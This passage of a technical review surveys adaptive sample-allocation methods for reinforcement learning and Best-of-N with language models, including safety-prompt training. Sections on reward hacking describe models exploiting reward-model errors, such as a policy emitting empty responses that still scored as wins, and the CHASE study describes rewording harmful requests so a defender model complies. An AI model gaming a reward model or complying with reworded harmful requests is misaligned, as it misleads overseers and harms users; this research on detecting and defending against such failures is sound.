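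One version estimates each problem's success rate, p, from earlier training steps. It makes the number of samples proportional to 1/√p and applies the other 1/√p as a weight in the update. Two other versions need no estimates, because sampling until the first success takes 1/p samples on average. They sample each problem in rounds, up to a limit of 32 responses. One stops early when it has enough correct answers, and the other when it has enough of both correct and incorrect ones. Both then train on four of the responses and correct the weights.

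The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on four sets of mathematics problems, with 32 attempts per problem.

| Method | Samples generated per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 45.3% |
| GRPO | 8 | 46.1% |
| GRPO | 16 | 47.3% |
| Reinforce-Ada, estimated success rates | about 8 | 46.5% |
| Reinforce-Ada, until both outcomes appear | about 8 to 10 | 47.6% |

The closest comparison at equal budget is between the version with estimates and GRPO with eight samples, which differ by only 0.4 points. The version that waits for both outcomes did better, matching GRPO with 16 samples. But sampling in rounds is slow, because each round must wait for its longest response. A training step took 2.8 times as long as with four-sample GRPO, and 1.6 times as long for a 7-billion-parameter model. The version that waits for both outcomes also gained 1.1 to 1.3 points over GRPO on three other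 models, though GRPO used only four samples per problem there.

Sampling each prompt until both correct and incorrect answers appeared consistently worked better than sampling only until correct answers appeared. Late in training, correct answers are common, so the correct-only rule stops early and often produces a group with no failures, while the rule requiring both continues until some appear. The amount of sampling needed to get both fell at first, then rose after about 300 steps as failures became rare. Sampling until rare failures appear could also be useful on safety prompts.

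Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets*, propose SARA (Sequential Adaptive Rollout Allocation), which does the opposite with hard problems. It samples each problem a few times and abandons those that look unlikely to produce a mixed group, then spends the savings on new problems. After n identical outcomes, it estimates the chance that a full group of k samples will be mixed as

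(k − n) / (k + 1)

The estimate uses the same uniform prior as HORA. In the experiments, k is 8 and SARA drops a problem when the estimate falls below 0.45. After three identical outcomes, the estimate is 5/9, or about 0.56, so SARA keeps sampling. After four, it is 4/9, or about 0.44, so SARA drops the problem.

SARA is therefore more likely than DAPO's filter to drop difficult problems. A problem with a 5% success rate has a 34% chance of producing a mixed group in eight samples, but only a 19% chance in the first four. Nomand and colleagues put the loss from abandoning groups that would have become mixed at 8.6%.

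With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SARA scored 53.3% on five benchmarks, slightly below the 54.0% for DAPO-style filtering, but used 22% fewer samples. Uniform GRPO scored only 46.5%, but used less than a third as many samples as SARA. DPS, which predicts from past results which problems will be useful, scored 53.1% with no more samples than uniform GRPO, so most of SARA's advantage over uniform allocation could be achieved without extra samples. Combining SARA with DPS gave 54.9%, with about 40% more samples than uniform GRPO.

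These results deserve less weight than the others because the scores are hard to reconcile with other work. Nomand and colleagues report 80.2% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-3B before training, but Wang and colleagues measured 27.6% for a model of the same name. After training it with GRPO, they measured 59.9%.

### Accuracy over many tries

Average accuracy can hide losses on hard problems. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems in a test and never solves the rest. A second model solves the same half 90% of the time and the rest 5% of the time. The first has higher accuracy on a single try, 50% compared with 47.5%. But with 1,024 tries per problem, the first still solves only half the problems, and the second almost certainly solves them all.

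Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With 1,024 attempts, a model has a better than 99.9% chance of solving a problem with a 1% success rate, so improvement on easier problems makes almost no difference. Raising a problem's success rate from 0.01% to 0.1% adds less than 0.1 percentage points to single-attempt accuracy, but it raises the chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts from 10% to 64%.

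This makes pass@k a good measure of coverage. It estimates how many similar problems would get at least one correct answer if the developer used the trained model to generate the next dataset.

Wang and colleagues used this measure to test HORA, their method of allocating samples by the chance of a further success. HORA and uniform GRPO both averaged 32 samples per problem, and HORA used eight of its samples as pilots. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B.

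| | MATH-500, 1 try | MATH-500, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 1,024 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9% | 94.2% | 2.6% | 70.0% |
| Uniform GRPO | 70.8% | 93.4% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| HORA | 73.9% | 94.4% | 9.2% | 73.3% |

Uniform GRPO greatly improved single-try accuracy, but the model solved slightly fewer problems over many tries than it did before training. HORA avoided this decline. Across three sizes of Qwen2.5 and four benchmarks, HORA beat uniform GRPO over many tries in ten of twelve comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. Single-try accuracy was similar for the two smaller models and higher with HORA for the largest. But for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the untrained version still did best over many tries on three of the four benchmarks.

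The largest gain on AIME 2025 came from Qwen3-1.7B trained on DAPO's problems. With 1,024 tries, it scored 56.7% after uniform GRPO and 70.0% after HORA, though its single-try accuracy was slightly lower with HORA (3.9%, against 4.1% with GRPO). AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 13.3-point gain amounts to four problems, and most of the other gains on this test were two problems.

Lucky guesses are another concern. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of answering a given problem correctly at least once in 1,024 tries. Wang and colleagues found that HORA produced longer responses than GRPO and kept more randomness in its sampling. Part of its advantage on AIME may therefore come from trying a wider range of answers. On MATH-500, where many answers are harder to guess, its gains with 256 tries were between 0.2 and 1 point.

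VIP's results show that an adaptive rule can also reduce accuracy over many tries. In the 24 comparisons from Nguyen and colleagues, accuracy over 32 tries rose in 20, fell in three and stayed the same in one. In all three that fell, average accuracy was unchanged or higher. The largest drop was for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLOO on AIME 2025, from 45% to 34%, while average accuracy stayed at 11%.

Few of the other studies make such losses easy to detect. Knapsack RL's counts of solved and unsolved problems directly measure coverage on the training set, and Xiong and colleagues also analyze accuracy by difficulty. The main results for GVM and SARA are single-try averages over benchmarks, which can rise even if the model gets worse at the hardest problems. None of these measures separates rare kinds of problem from common ones of the same difficulty.

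### Opposite rules that both beat uniform allocation

VIP gives few samples to problems the model almost never solves, while HORA gives them many, yet both usually do better than giving every problem the same number. Nguyen and colleagues found that both kinds of rule helped in a single experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Average accuracy on AIME 2024 was 3.4% with equal allocation, 6.8% with a rule based on inverse accuracy, which favors hard problems, and 9.7% with VIP.

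*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison of objectives. Its method, AdaRoll-GRPO, chooses one problem at a time and updates its estimates after each result. Before training, it works backward from the end of the budget to find the best next choice for every possible record of successes and failures, and stores these choices in a table. The table grows very quickly with the number of problems, so the method suits small batches.

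Moradi Kalarde and colleagues tried six objectives on mathematics, logic and commonsense questions, using the same number of samples as GRPO. One objective counts the problems with at least one success. Another maximizes the lowest reward variance of any problem in the batch, so it directs samples to the problem with the least even mix of successes and failures. They tested four models on up to four datasets each, for a total of 14 settings and 84 adaptive runs.

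Of those 84 runs, 75 beat uniform GRPO, three tied with it and six did worse. The objective based on the lowest variance came first most often, but in only six of the 14 settings. For Llama 3.1-8B on the MATH dataset, uniform GRPO scored 42.6% and the six objectives scored between 44.0% and 48.6%. For Qwen2-Math-1.5B on the same dataset, only two of the six beat uniform GRPO. Gains tended to be larger on datasets where difficulty varied more, as expected if the gains come from moving samples between easy and hard problems.

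Such different rules probably succeed partly because they all give few samples to easy problems. In HORA's run with Qwen2.5-7B, the model solved 51% of problems in all eight pilot samples. HORA gave these problems 12% of the remaining samples, compared with 51% under uniform allocation. VIP also gives few samples to problems that the model almost always solves. Uniform allocation gives these problems so many samples that moving some of them almost anywhere else may help.

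Direct comparisons between the rules are rare. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several of them and counted how many of the 30 AIME 2025 problems each model solved at least once in 1,024 tries:

- HORA solved 21.
- Uniform GRPO solved 19.
- VIP's rule solved 18.
- DARS, which gives extra samples to hard problems up to a cap of 32 each, solved 15. It may not have used its whole budget.

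HORA and VIP did about equally well up to 128 tries, and HORA did better from 256 tries on. This fits the theory, since VIP's formula neglects problems that can be measured only with many tries. But HORA's lead is only three problems, and its developers ran the test.

The advantage also disappeared when Wang and colleagues cut the average from 32 samples per problem to 16 but kept the eight pilot samples. HORA and uniform GRPO then each solved 18 problems. On AIME 2025, HORA's uniform prior did better than any of the learned predictors of difficulty they tried, including the one from VIP.

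Moving too many samples to hard problems can also hurt performance. The rule that gave every remaining sample to problems with no passes in the pilots scored 3.8 points below even uniform GRPO on MATH-500 on a single try.

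## Experiments with reward models and human preferences

Most requests to a language model have no answer key. To score the responses, a developer needs either a reward model, which is cheap to run but makes mistakes, or human labelers, who are expensive. The experiments outside mathematics therefore address how to divide samples among prompts when a reward model scores them, and how to use a small number of human labels.

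### AdaBoN against equal shares

Raman and colleagues tested AdaBoN, their two-round version of Best-of-N, on all 12 pairings of four language models (7 or 8 billion parameters each) and three reward models. They took prompts from AlpacaEval (general instructions), HH-RLHF (conversations that test helpfulness and harmlessness) and PKU-SafeRLHF (safety prompts). From each set they drew 50 batches of five prompts, with an average of 120 samples per prompt. AdaBoN divided 450 of each batch's 600 samples equally among the prompts and could vary the allocation of only the remaining 150.

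The main measure is the batch win rate, which is how often the sum of the five best rewards is higher with AdaBoN than with equal shares. A tie counts as half a win, so 0.5 means no difference. The table gives the range across the 12 pairs.

| Prompt set | Median batch win rate | Share of batches with a win rate above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.54 to 0.62 | 76% to 100% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.53 to 0.60 | 54% to 98% |
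| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.49 to 0.61 | 38% to 98% |

The gains are consistent but modest. On AlpacaEval, AdaBoN's win rate against equal shares is typically 0.58. The win rate rises by as much as 0.15 as the batch grows from 3 prompts to 20, probably because luck on individual prompts averages out and AdaBoN has more prompts to choose from.

Raman and colleagues also measured how large a budget, split equally across prompts, AdaBoN can match. On AlpacaEval the median was 148 to 153 samples per prompt, and they describe AdaBoN as competitive with budgets 20% larger than its own. This measure overstates the gain, though, because a smaller budget sometimes beats a larger one by luck. For a single prompt, 120 samples without adaptation would score about 131.

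On the safety prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, AdaBoN beat equal shares in only 38% of batches with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the language model and ArmoRM as the reward model, compared with at least 74% for every other pair. The 38% figure is closer to no effect than to harm, because Raman and colleagues estimated each batch's win rate from 100 runs, and a method exactly as good as equal shares would have an estimated win rate above 0.5 in a little under half of the batches.

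They attribute this to left-skewed rewards. Most prompts for this pair have a long tail of bad responses and little chance of a much better one, so it hardly matters which prompt gets the extra samples. The same language model's rewards were much less skewed with the other two reward models, so the skew depends on the scoring as well as the responses.

Skewness also explains why a simpler rule failed. Raman and colleagues tried dividing the last 150 samples in proportion to the standard deviation of each prompt's pilot rewards. This rule had median win rates of 0.48 to 0.50 against equal shares on AlpacaEval. Standard deviation counts bad responses as much as good ones, so a prompt with a long tail of terrible responses gets extra samples even if more sampling wouldn't find a better response.

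A batch total can rise while some of its prompts do worse, so Raman and colleagues also calculated how often AdaBoN's best response to a single prompt matched or beat the best response under equal shares. The medians were 0.51 to 0.52. These figures are averages over the five prompts in a batch, and Raman and colleagues published them only for AlpacaEval, so the published results don't show whether particular safety prompts did worse.

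The large pilot round limits how much a prompt can lose. A prompt that gets no more samples after its 90 pilot samples still has a 90/210, or 43%, chance of beating the best of 120 independent samples. No prompt can do worse than that on average, at least as measured by reward model scores. With fewer pilot samples, this minimum would be lower.

### Choosing which prompts to label

When people provide the scores, labels can cost far more than samples. A developer with 10,000 prompts might have money for only 100 labels, too few to divide equally among the prompts. Developers usually choose which prompts to label at random instead. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proved in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that random choice can leave a large error on a rare prompt.

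In their setting, a labeler sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The probability of picking response a over response b is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

where r is the response's true reward. Das and colleagues assume that this reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. The learner has to estimate the weights from the labels, and its performance is the loss in reward on the single worst prompt.

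The proof constructs a case with two features, which we can call helpfulness and safety for illustration. For each of 9,999 ordinary prompts, the two responses are equally safe, but one is more helpful. For the one remaining prompt, the better response is less helpful but much safer. The true reward gives weight to both features.

With the numbers in the proof, a random choice of 100 prompts misses the unusual one at least 98% of the time. The labels then show only that people prefer helpful responses, so the estimated reward puts all its weight on helpfulness and ranks the unsafe response first on the missed prompt. The loss is "constant" in that it doesn't shrink as labels are added, as long as there are far fewer labels than prompts.

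Active Preference Optimization (APO) chooses both the prompt and the pair of responses. At each step it requests a label for the pair whose difference in reward is most uncertain, given the features compared so far. In the example, one label on an ordinary prompt reduces the uncertainty about helpfulness but not about safety, so APO would choose the unusual prompt by its second label at the latest. Das and colleagues proved an upper bound on APO's worst-prompt loss that falls roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels, so four times as many labels roughly halve the bound. The published version (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) adds a lower bound showing that no method could do much better in general.

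This is the clearest theoretical case for an adaptive rule that protects rare prompts, but it requires features that distinguish the rare prompt. If the features described only helpfulness, nothing would lead APO to select the rare prompt, and a label on it would distort the estimate of helpfulness.

Das and colleagues first trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier providing the labels. A reward model trained on the 5% of the 5,000 available pairs that APO chose was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. They then used the HH-RLHF data with Gemma-2B, and the final model trained on pairs chosen by APO beat the one trained on randomly chosen pairs 60% to 40%.

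The second test used a training set in which 4,500 of the 8,000 pairs were close calls and only 1,000 had a clear winner. The paper acknowledges that this makes careful selection more important. Another reward model stood in for the human labelers. The results of both experiments are averages over test prompts, so neither measured the loss on the worst prompt.

### Choosing responses and repeating judgments

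Other methods choose which responses to compare and leave the prompts as they are. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, developed an early one called SEA, which chooses responses by Thompson sampling, a bandit strategy from Thompson (1933). The learner randomly draws one reward function from those that fit the data so far, then acts as if it were correct. It tries uncertain responses because some of the plausible functions rate them highly. In tests on models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, SEA needed fewer labels than earlier active methods.

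Two studies also examine how to choose comparisons. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) choose which responses to label for each prompt, favoring pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. The resulting datasets matched or beat those built without active selection, using as little as one-sixth of the labeled data. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that many active methods use criteria from classical experimental design that don't suit preference data. Their two algorithms needed fewer labels than existing methods on real and artificial data.

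Best-of-N can supply one response in a preference pair, so how a developer picks the pair matters. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) points out that a higher-scoring response may be better without making the comparison more informative. Sampling more responses to a prompt could therefore improve the best one but add little to a preference dataset.

MetaAPO, from *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025), chooses which prompts to generate new responses for. It starts with an existing set of preference pairs and measures how well the current model agrees with each one. A small neural network turns that score into a weight between 0 and 1, which guides the choice of prompts. MetaAPO updates the network during training to improve its estimate of how much new data would help.

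*LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) allocates repeated judgments rather than prompts or responses. A language model used as a judge may score the same response differently each time, so developers often ask it several times and average the scores. If a response's scores have standard deviation σ and the judge scores it n times, the typical error of the average is σ/√n. To make the largest error as small as possible, every response should have the same error, so n should be proportional to σ².

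Suppose a developer can collect 100 judgments to score ten responses. The judgments have a standard deviation of 2 points for one response and 0.5 for each of the other nine. If each response gets ten judgments, the standard error of the first one's average score is about 0.63. If the first gets 64 judgments and the others get 4 each, the error is 0.25 for every response. The true standard deviations are unknown in practice, so Saha and colleagues estimate them as they collect judgments. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated responses, their method had a much lower worst-case error than dividing the judgments equally.

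The method corrects for a judge's inconsistency but not its bias. If a judge calls a harmful response safe every time, the standard deviation of its judgments is zero and the method soon stops collecting them. More judgments would repeat the same mistake, so a developer would need a different judge or a person to catch it.

### When random choice does as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found little benefit from active selection. They trained small open models with online DPO, a form of Direct Preference Optimization in which the current model generates the responses. Their active method selected the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs of responses that differed most in the reward implied by the model's own probabilities. They compared this with choosing pairs at random, using the same number of labels.

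The experiments on harmlessness prompts covered 12 combinations of model and judge, with three training runs each. Active and random selection each had the higher average win rate against the starting model in six combinations. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection had the higher win rate for all three models, by as much as 85% to 66%. Active selection also took 20 times as long per training cycle, 181 seconds instead of 9.

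The main benefit of active selection was stability. Gemma-2B sometimes collapsed when trained on random pairs. When the judge was Beaver, a safety-specific reward model, training on random pairs lowered Gemma-2B's accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, and the drop varied greatly between runs. With active selection, accuracy didn't fall. This advantage was much smaller for the other two models.

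These results are hard to reconcile with the sixfold saving that Melikidze and colleagues report. However, the two studies use different selection rules and baselines, and Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, on models with at most 7 billion parameters. The cost of a label also matters, because three extra minutes of GPU time cost little compared with a doctor's fee for judging medical advice, but a lot compared with another query to a judge model. Active selection is therefore most promising where labels require scarce expertise.

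### More samples find more of the reward model's errors

Oh and colleagues show how training a model against a reward model can go wrong. In one run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver reward model, the responses got shorter until, from step 500, all 16 they checked were empty. By Beaver's scores, the model still beat its starting version more than 70% of the time.

Best-of-N can exploit such errors without any training, since it selects the response with the highest score. The more responses it samples, the more likely it is to find one that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang et al., 2026) shows it on the GSM8K word problems, using up to 512 responses to each of 1,319 problems. For all three language models tested, the reward of the selected response kept rising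 with N, while its accuracy peaked and then fell.

Average quality can also improve while serious mistakes become more common. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) tested Best-of-N on 1,000 film-review prompts. Increasing N from 1 to 32 raised the average true reward, but the number of unacceptable responses that the reward model rated as good rose from 104 to 210. For safety data, that count may matter more than the average.

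Over-optimization doesn't happen with every reward model. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, responses in the top eighth of scores were at least as accurate as the average response. The other six were all in code generation. For three of the reward models in those six, even choosing the higher-scored of two programs gave lower accuracy than choosing one at random, and choosing the highest-scored of 32 lowered accuracy by 8 to 17 percentage points.

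Gui and colleagues explain the difference by treating a score as true quality plus an error. What matters is how often very large errors occur:

- If errors follow a normal distribution, where very large ones are extremely rare, more samples keep improving the selected response.
- If large errors are somewhat more common, as in a Laplace distribution, the improvement levels off.
- If the distribution has a heavy tail, the highest score eventually comes from a huge error, and the selected response is no better than a random one.

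This assumes that errors are unrelated to quality. If they vary more for bad responses than for good ones, even normally distributed errors can make Best-of-N worse than random choice.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found signs of that last pattern in real scores. They analyzed 2,878 combinations of problem and language model, with 10,000 responses each. Correct responses had higher average rewards, but the rewards of incorrect responses often varied more. Best-of-N picks a correct response only if the best-scoring correct one beats the best-scoring incorrect one, which usually depends on the higher average when there are few samples and on the wider spread when there are many.

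For normally distributed rewards, they estimate that the incorrect responses catch up at about

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards, for correct (c) and incorrect (w) responses. If correct responses score 1.5 points higher on average, and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 90. The formula is only a rough guide. It also leaves out the success rate. On a hard prompt, incorrect responses greatly outnumber correct ones, so they catch up sooner.

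Yano and colleagues suggest that reward hacking may be frequent, while Gui and colleagues found it rare. The number of samples may partly explain the difference, because Gui and colleagues used only 32 responses per prompt when they tested 13 reward models. But they also tested four reward models on mathematics problems with 256 answers each, and found no clear decline when the reward model saw both the question and the answer. They say that such tests guarantee nothing about larger budgets. AdaBoN's average of 120 samples per prompt is within the range of the mathematics test, but neither test included safety prompts.

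### Sending samples to the longest upper tail

AdaBoN gives extra samples to prompts whose pilot rewards suggest a long upper tail, meaning that a much higher score is still possible. The tail may exist because the model occasionally writes an excellent response or because the reward model occasionally greatly overrates one, and the pilot rewards look the same in both cases.

Suppose two prompts share a budget of 240 samples. For the first, response quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores it exactly. For the second, all responses are equally good, but the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. After 90 pilot samples per prompt, AdaBoN's rule would assign all 60 remaining samples to the second prompt because the predicted gains in reward are larger there.

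| | First prompt | Second prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples, compared with equal shares | 90 instead of 120 | 150 instead of 120 | 240 in both |
| Change in best reward | −0.10 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Change in true quality | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |

In experiments by Raman and colleagues, AdaBoN found higher rewards than dividing compute equally across prompts. However, they used the same reward model to choose the responses and to compare the results, so the published win rates could not reveal whether the responses got worse even as their scores rose. It would take a separate judge to establish whether the responses are also better or safer.

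Unequal sampling also tests the reward model more severely on some prompts than on others. With 90 samples, the selected response comes from the top 1% of the reward distribution about 60% of the time. AdaBoN can give one prompt in a batch of five up to 240 samples, which raises that figure to 91%. A reward model might be reliable for most responses but wrong about the top 1%, and an ordinary accuracy test would barely detect this.

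It is not yet known which prompts are most at risk. Reward models probably make larger errors on unfamiliar prompts, such as requests in a language that was rare in their training data. If so, AdaBoN might give rare prompts more than an equal share of samples and end up with worse examples for them. Counting samples per category would then make rare prompts look well served when they were not.

Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores didn't identify the risky cases, where limiting the number of samples would help. It scored 0.36 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Directly checking whether the top-scoring responses were correct scored 0.98, and the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.97. Both of these measures require responses with known outcomes.

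With such data, a developer can cap the number of samples. In the six problem cases, a cap chosen on half of the data raised accuracy on the other half by about 9 percentage points. Schweisthal and colleagues use a more cautious rule, which increases N only if the improvement over a single sample is statistically convincing. These caps apply to a whole task, but an adaptive allocator could set both a minimum and a maximum for each category of prompt.

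Yano and colleagues propose a method for capping the number of samples per prompt without using labels. It fits two bell curves to the reward scores, assumes that the curve with the higher average represents the correct responses, and stops sampling near the estimated n*. This saved samples and improved accuracy where over-optimization occurred. But the assumption would fail on a safety prompt if the reward model scored harmful responses higher on average. Another option is to combine several reward models, which reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

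## Experiments on safety prompts

Models often respond to a safety prompt much the same way each time, so a group of responses tends to be all safe or all unsafe. Several recent studies, mostly on open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, show how this limits training.

### Groups with no safe response

In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that write a long chain of reasoning before answering. In a preliminary run, they trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models with ordinary GRPO on harmful prompts, using a pass-or-fail safety reward. Half of the eight-response groups contained only unsafe responses, so every advantage in those groups was zero.

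The unsafe responses also became more varied. On the hardest prompts, their rate stayed high throughout training, while their semantic entropy, a measure of how much they differ in meaning, rose. Chen and colleagues call these two problems advantage collapse and unsafe diversification, and prove a theorem about each.

The first theorem applies the mixed-group formula from Knapsack RL to safety and shows that mixed groups become rare as a prompt's rate of safe responses approaches 0% or 100%. Chen and colleagues consider this more serious near 0%, because the model has the most to learn there.

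The second theorem describes what remains of the training objective once the advantages are zero. GRPO often includes two terms that don't depend on the reward. A KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference version of itself, and an entropy bonus encourages varied responses. Suppose every response within the model's reach is unsafe and earns the same reward. The objective is then highest when each response's probability is proportional to

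π_ref^α, where α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

Here π_ref is the response's probability under the reference model, and λ_KL and λ_H are the weights on the penalty and the bonus. Chen and colleagues set both weights to 1, which makes α equal to 1/2. If a model had two unsafe ways of responding, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, training would move them toward 75% and 25%, making the responses more varied but no safer.

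This result depends on the entropy bonus, because without one α is 1 and the probabilities do not change. It also assumes that sampling cannot produce safe responses. If they were only unlikely, the same flattening could make them more likely too.

The preliminary figure doesn't show how likely each prompt was to produce a safe response. If every prompt had a safe-response rate of 8.3%, half of all groups of eight would be entirely unsafe, but drawing 32 samples would produce at least one safe response for 94% of prompts. If half of the prompts had a rate of zero, extra samples wouldn't help with those prompts. Chen and colleagues don't give rates for individual prompts, so the truth could be anywhere between these cases.

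### Results by model

Chen and colleagues developed a method called Beacon to fix these problems, and their main experiments compared it with ordinary GRPO. They measured each model's average safety error, the mean of four percentages. Three are the rates of harmful responses on the prompt sets HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. The fourth is the over-refusal rate on XSTest, which is how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

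| Model | Before training | GRPO | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% | 24.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6% | 15.5% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.7% | 24.7% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1% | 16.1% | 6.3% |

GRPO more than halved the safety error of the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but slightly raised that of Qwen3-4B. The increase comes entirely from StrongREJECT, where Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful responses rose from 8.3% to 32.0%. Its rates on HarmBench and WildJailbreak fell by about 6 and 9 percentage points. Qwen3-8B improved on StrongREJECT, so the Qwen3-4B result may be specific to one training run.

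Chen and colleagues also tried three published remedies for vanishing advantages on Qwen3-8B. With these remedies, the model's safety error was 16.1% to 16.5%, no better than with ordinary GRPO. The remedies change how GRPO turns rewards into advantages, but this can't show the model what a safe response looks like when every response in the group is unsafe.

### Supplying a safe answer

Beacon adds a safe reference answer for every harmful prompt and trains the model on it alongside the GRPO update. The model therefore has something to learn from even when all eight of its own responses are unsafe. Beacon also drops the two responses in each group whose advantages differ least, and it has separate rules for harmless prompts.

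On Qwen3-8B, leaving out the reference answers more than doubled the safety error, from 1.9% to 4.7%. Most of the improvement over GRPO remained, so the references explain only part of Beacon's success. When Chen and colleagues added references to a version with only the filtering step, the share of safe responses to harmful prompts rose from 24% to 50%. The version with every part except the references also reached 50%.

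Beacon's reward model gives graded scores, so a group whose responses are all unsafe can still have a highest-scoring one. Chen and colleagues warn that this unsafe response may get a positive advantage and become more likely. The preferred response in preference data can also be unsafe. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used a language model to check the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, whose labels mark the safer of two responses. The model classified 82% of the preferred responses as unsafe.

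The reference answers came from earlier work on the same families of models. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had each model write its own safe answers by telling it that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. A safety classifier removed any unsafe responses, and the model then trained on the rest without the added instruction. This alone reduced Qwen3-8B's safety error from 19.6% to 4.5%. On the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, the method reached a safety error of 29.7%, compared with 37.0% for GRPO, and took about one-seventh as long.

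Changing the instruction can save many samples. If a model refuses a harmful request once in 1,000 attempts, a developer needs about 2,300 samples for a 90% chance of at least one refusal. If the added instruction raised the rate to 50%, four samples would give a 94% chance.

Lee and colleagues also tested the opposite approach, taking data only from prompts that the model already handles well. They drew five responses to each prompt without the instruction and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. After training on this data, Qwen3-8B had a safety error of 21.3%, slightly worse than before training. If a prompt's responses are safe with probability p, it passes this filter with probability p⁵, which is 95% when p is 99%, 3% when p is 50%, and 0.001% when p is 10%. Keeping every prompt with at least one safe response would have retained 97% of the prompts at 50% and 41% of those at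 10%.

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found a similar lack of contrast with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained one model to reword harmful requests so that a second model, the defender, would comply. They then trained the defender with GRPO on about 800 plain requests it already refused and about 800 reworded ones it had complied with. For both kinds, the responses sampled for the same request were usually too similar to give a strong signal. Even so, the defender went from refusing none of the reworded requests to refusing 48%, which suggests that sampling sometimes produced a refusal.

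To make the refusals more reliable, Markasserithodi and colleagues sampled the defender again at a high temperature, a setting that makes responses more varied. They kept the best refusal for each reworded request, and if the samples contained no refusal, another language model wrote one. After the defender was trained on these refusals, its average score for harmful compliance fell by 43% across five kinds of attack not used in training.

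Both methods therefore supply answers for the prompts that would get the most samples under a rule aimed at a first success. If a safe answer is easy to write, a developer has little reason to draw hundreds of samples to find one. A sensible compromise would be to cap the number of samples, perhaps at 32, and write answers for the prompts that still have no safe response. Neither study compared written answers with extra samples at equal cost, so the best cap is unknown.

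A written answer helps much less on prompts that the model nearly always handles safely, because GRPO lacks an example of the rare failure on those prompts.

### The allocation rules applied to safety prompts

None of these studies compares allocation rules on safety prompts. AdaBoN's test on PKU-SafeRLHF comes closest, but it measured reward scores without training a model. The formulas can still show which prompts would get more samples under each rule.

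Suppose five safety prompts share 160 samples, or 32 each under an equal split. The model responds safely to them 0.1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99.9% of the time. The table uses the same settings as the earlier comparison of the five rules. HORA's figures are based on the most likely results from eight pilot samples per prompt, which are 0, 0, 4, 8 and 8 safe responses. The last column reverses AdaBoN's objective from finding a first safe response to finding a first unsafe one.

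| Safe-response rate | AdaBoN's objective | HORA | GVM | Knapsack RL | VIP | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 58 or 59 | 21 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 10% | 45 | 58 or 59 | 65 | 80 | 41 | 3 |
| 50% | 10 | 19 | 30 | 17 | 68 | 10 |
| 90% | 3 | 12 | 23 | 59 | 41 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 12 | 21 | 2 | 5 | 100 |

AdaBoN's objective and HORA, which are both designed to find a success, allocate more samples to the prompt that the model almost always gets wrong. VIP and GVM, which reduce gradient variance, allocate fewer, as does Knapsack RL. The extra samples may not help much, because even 100 samples have only a 9.5% chance of including a safe response.

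As in the earlier comparison, the prompt that the model almost always gets right loses samples under all five rules. GVM gives it the most samples, 21, but they provide only a 2% chance of seeing a failure. If a model fails once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing a failure is 0.8% in 8 samples, 3% in 32 and 12% in 128.

A rule designed to find failures gives this prompt 100 samples. The rule would suit GRPO or preference data but not rejection sampling, because it gives only 2 samples to the prompt that most needs a safe example. A developer could also use pilots to see which outcome is missing for each prompt, then sample to find that one. Reinforce-Ada already does something similar by sampling until both outcomes appear, but its limit of 32 responses is too low for failures this rare.

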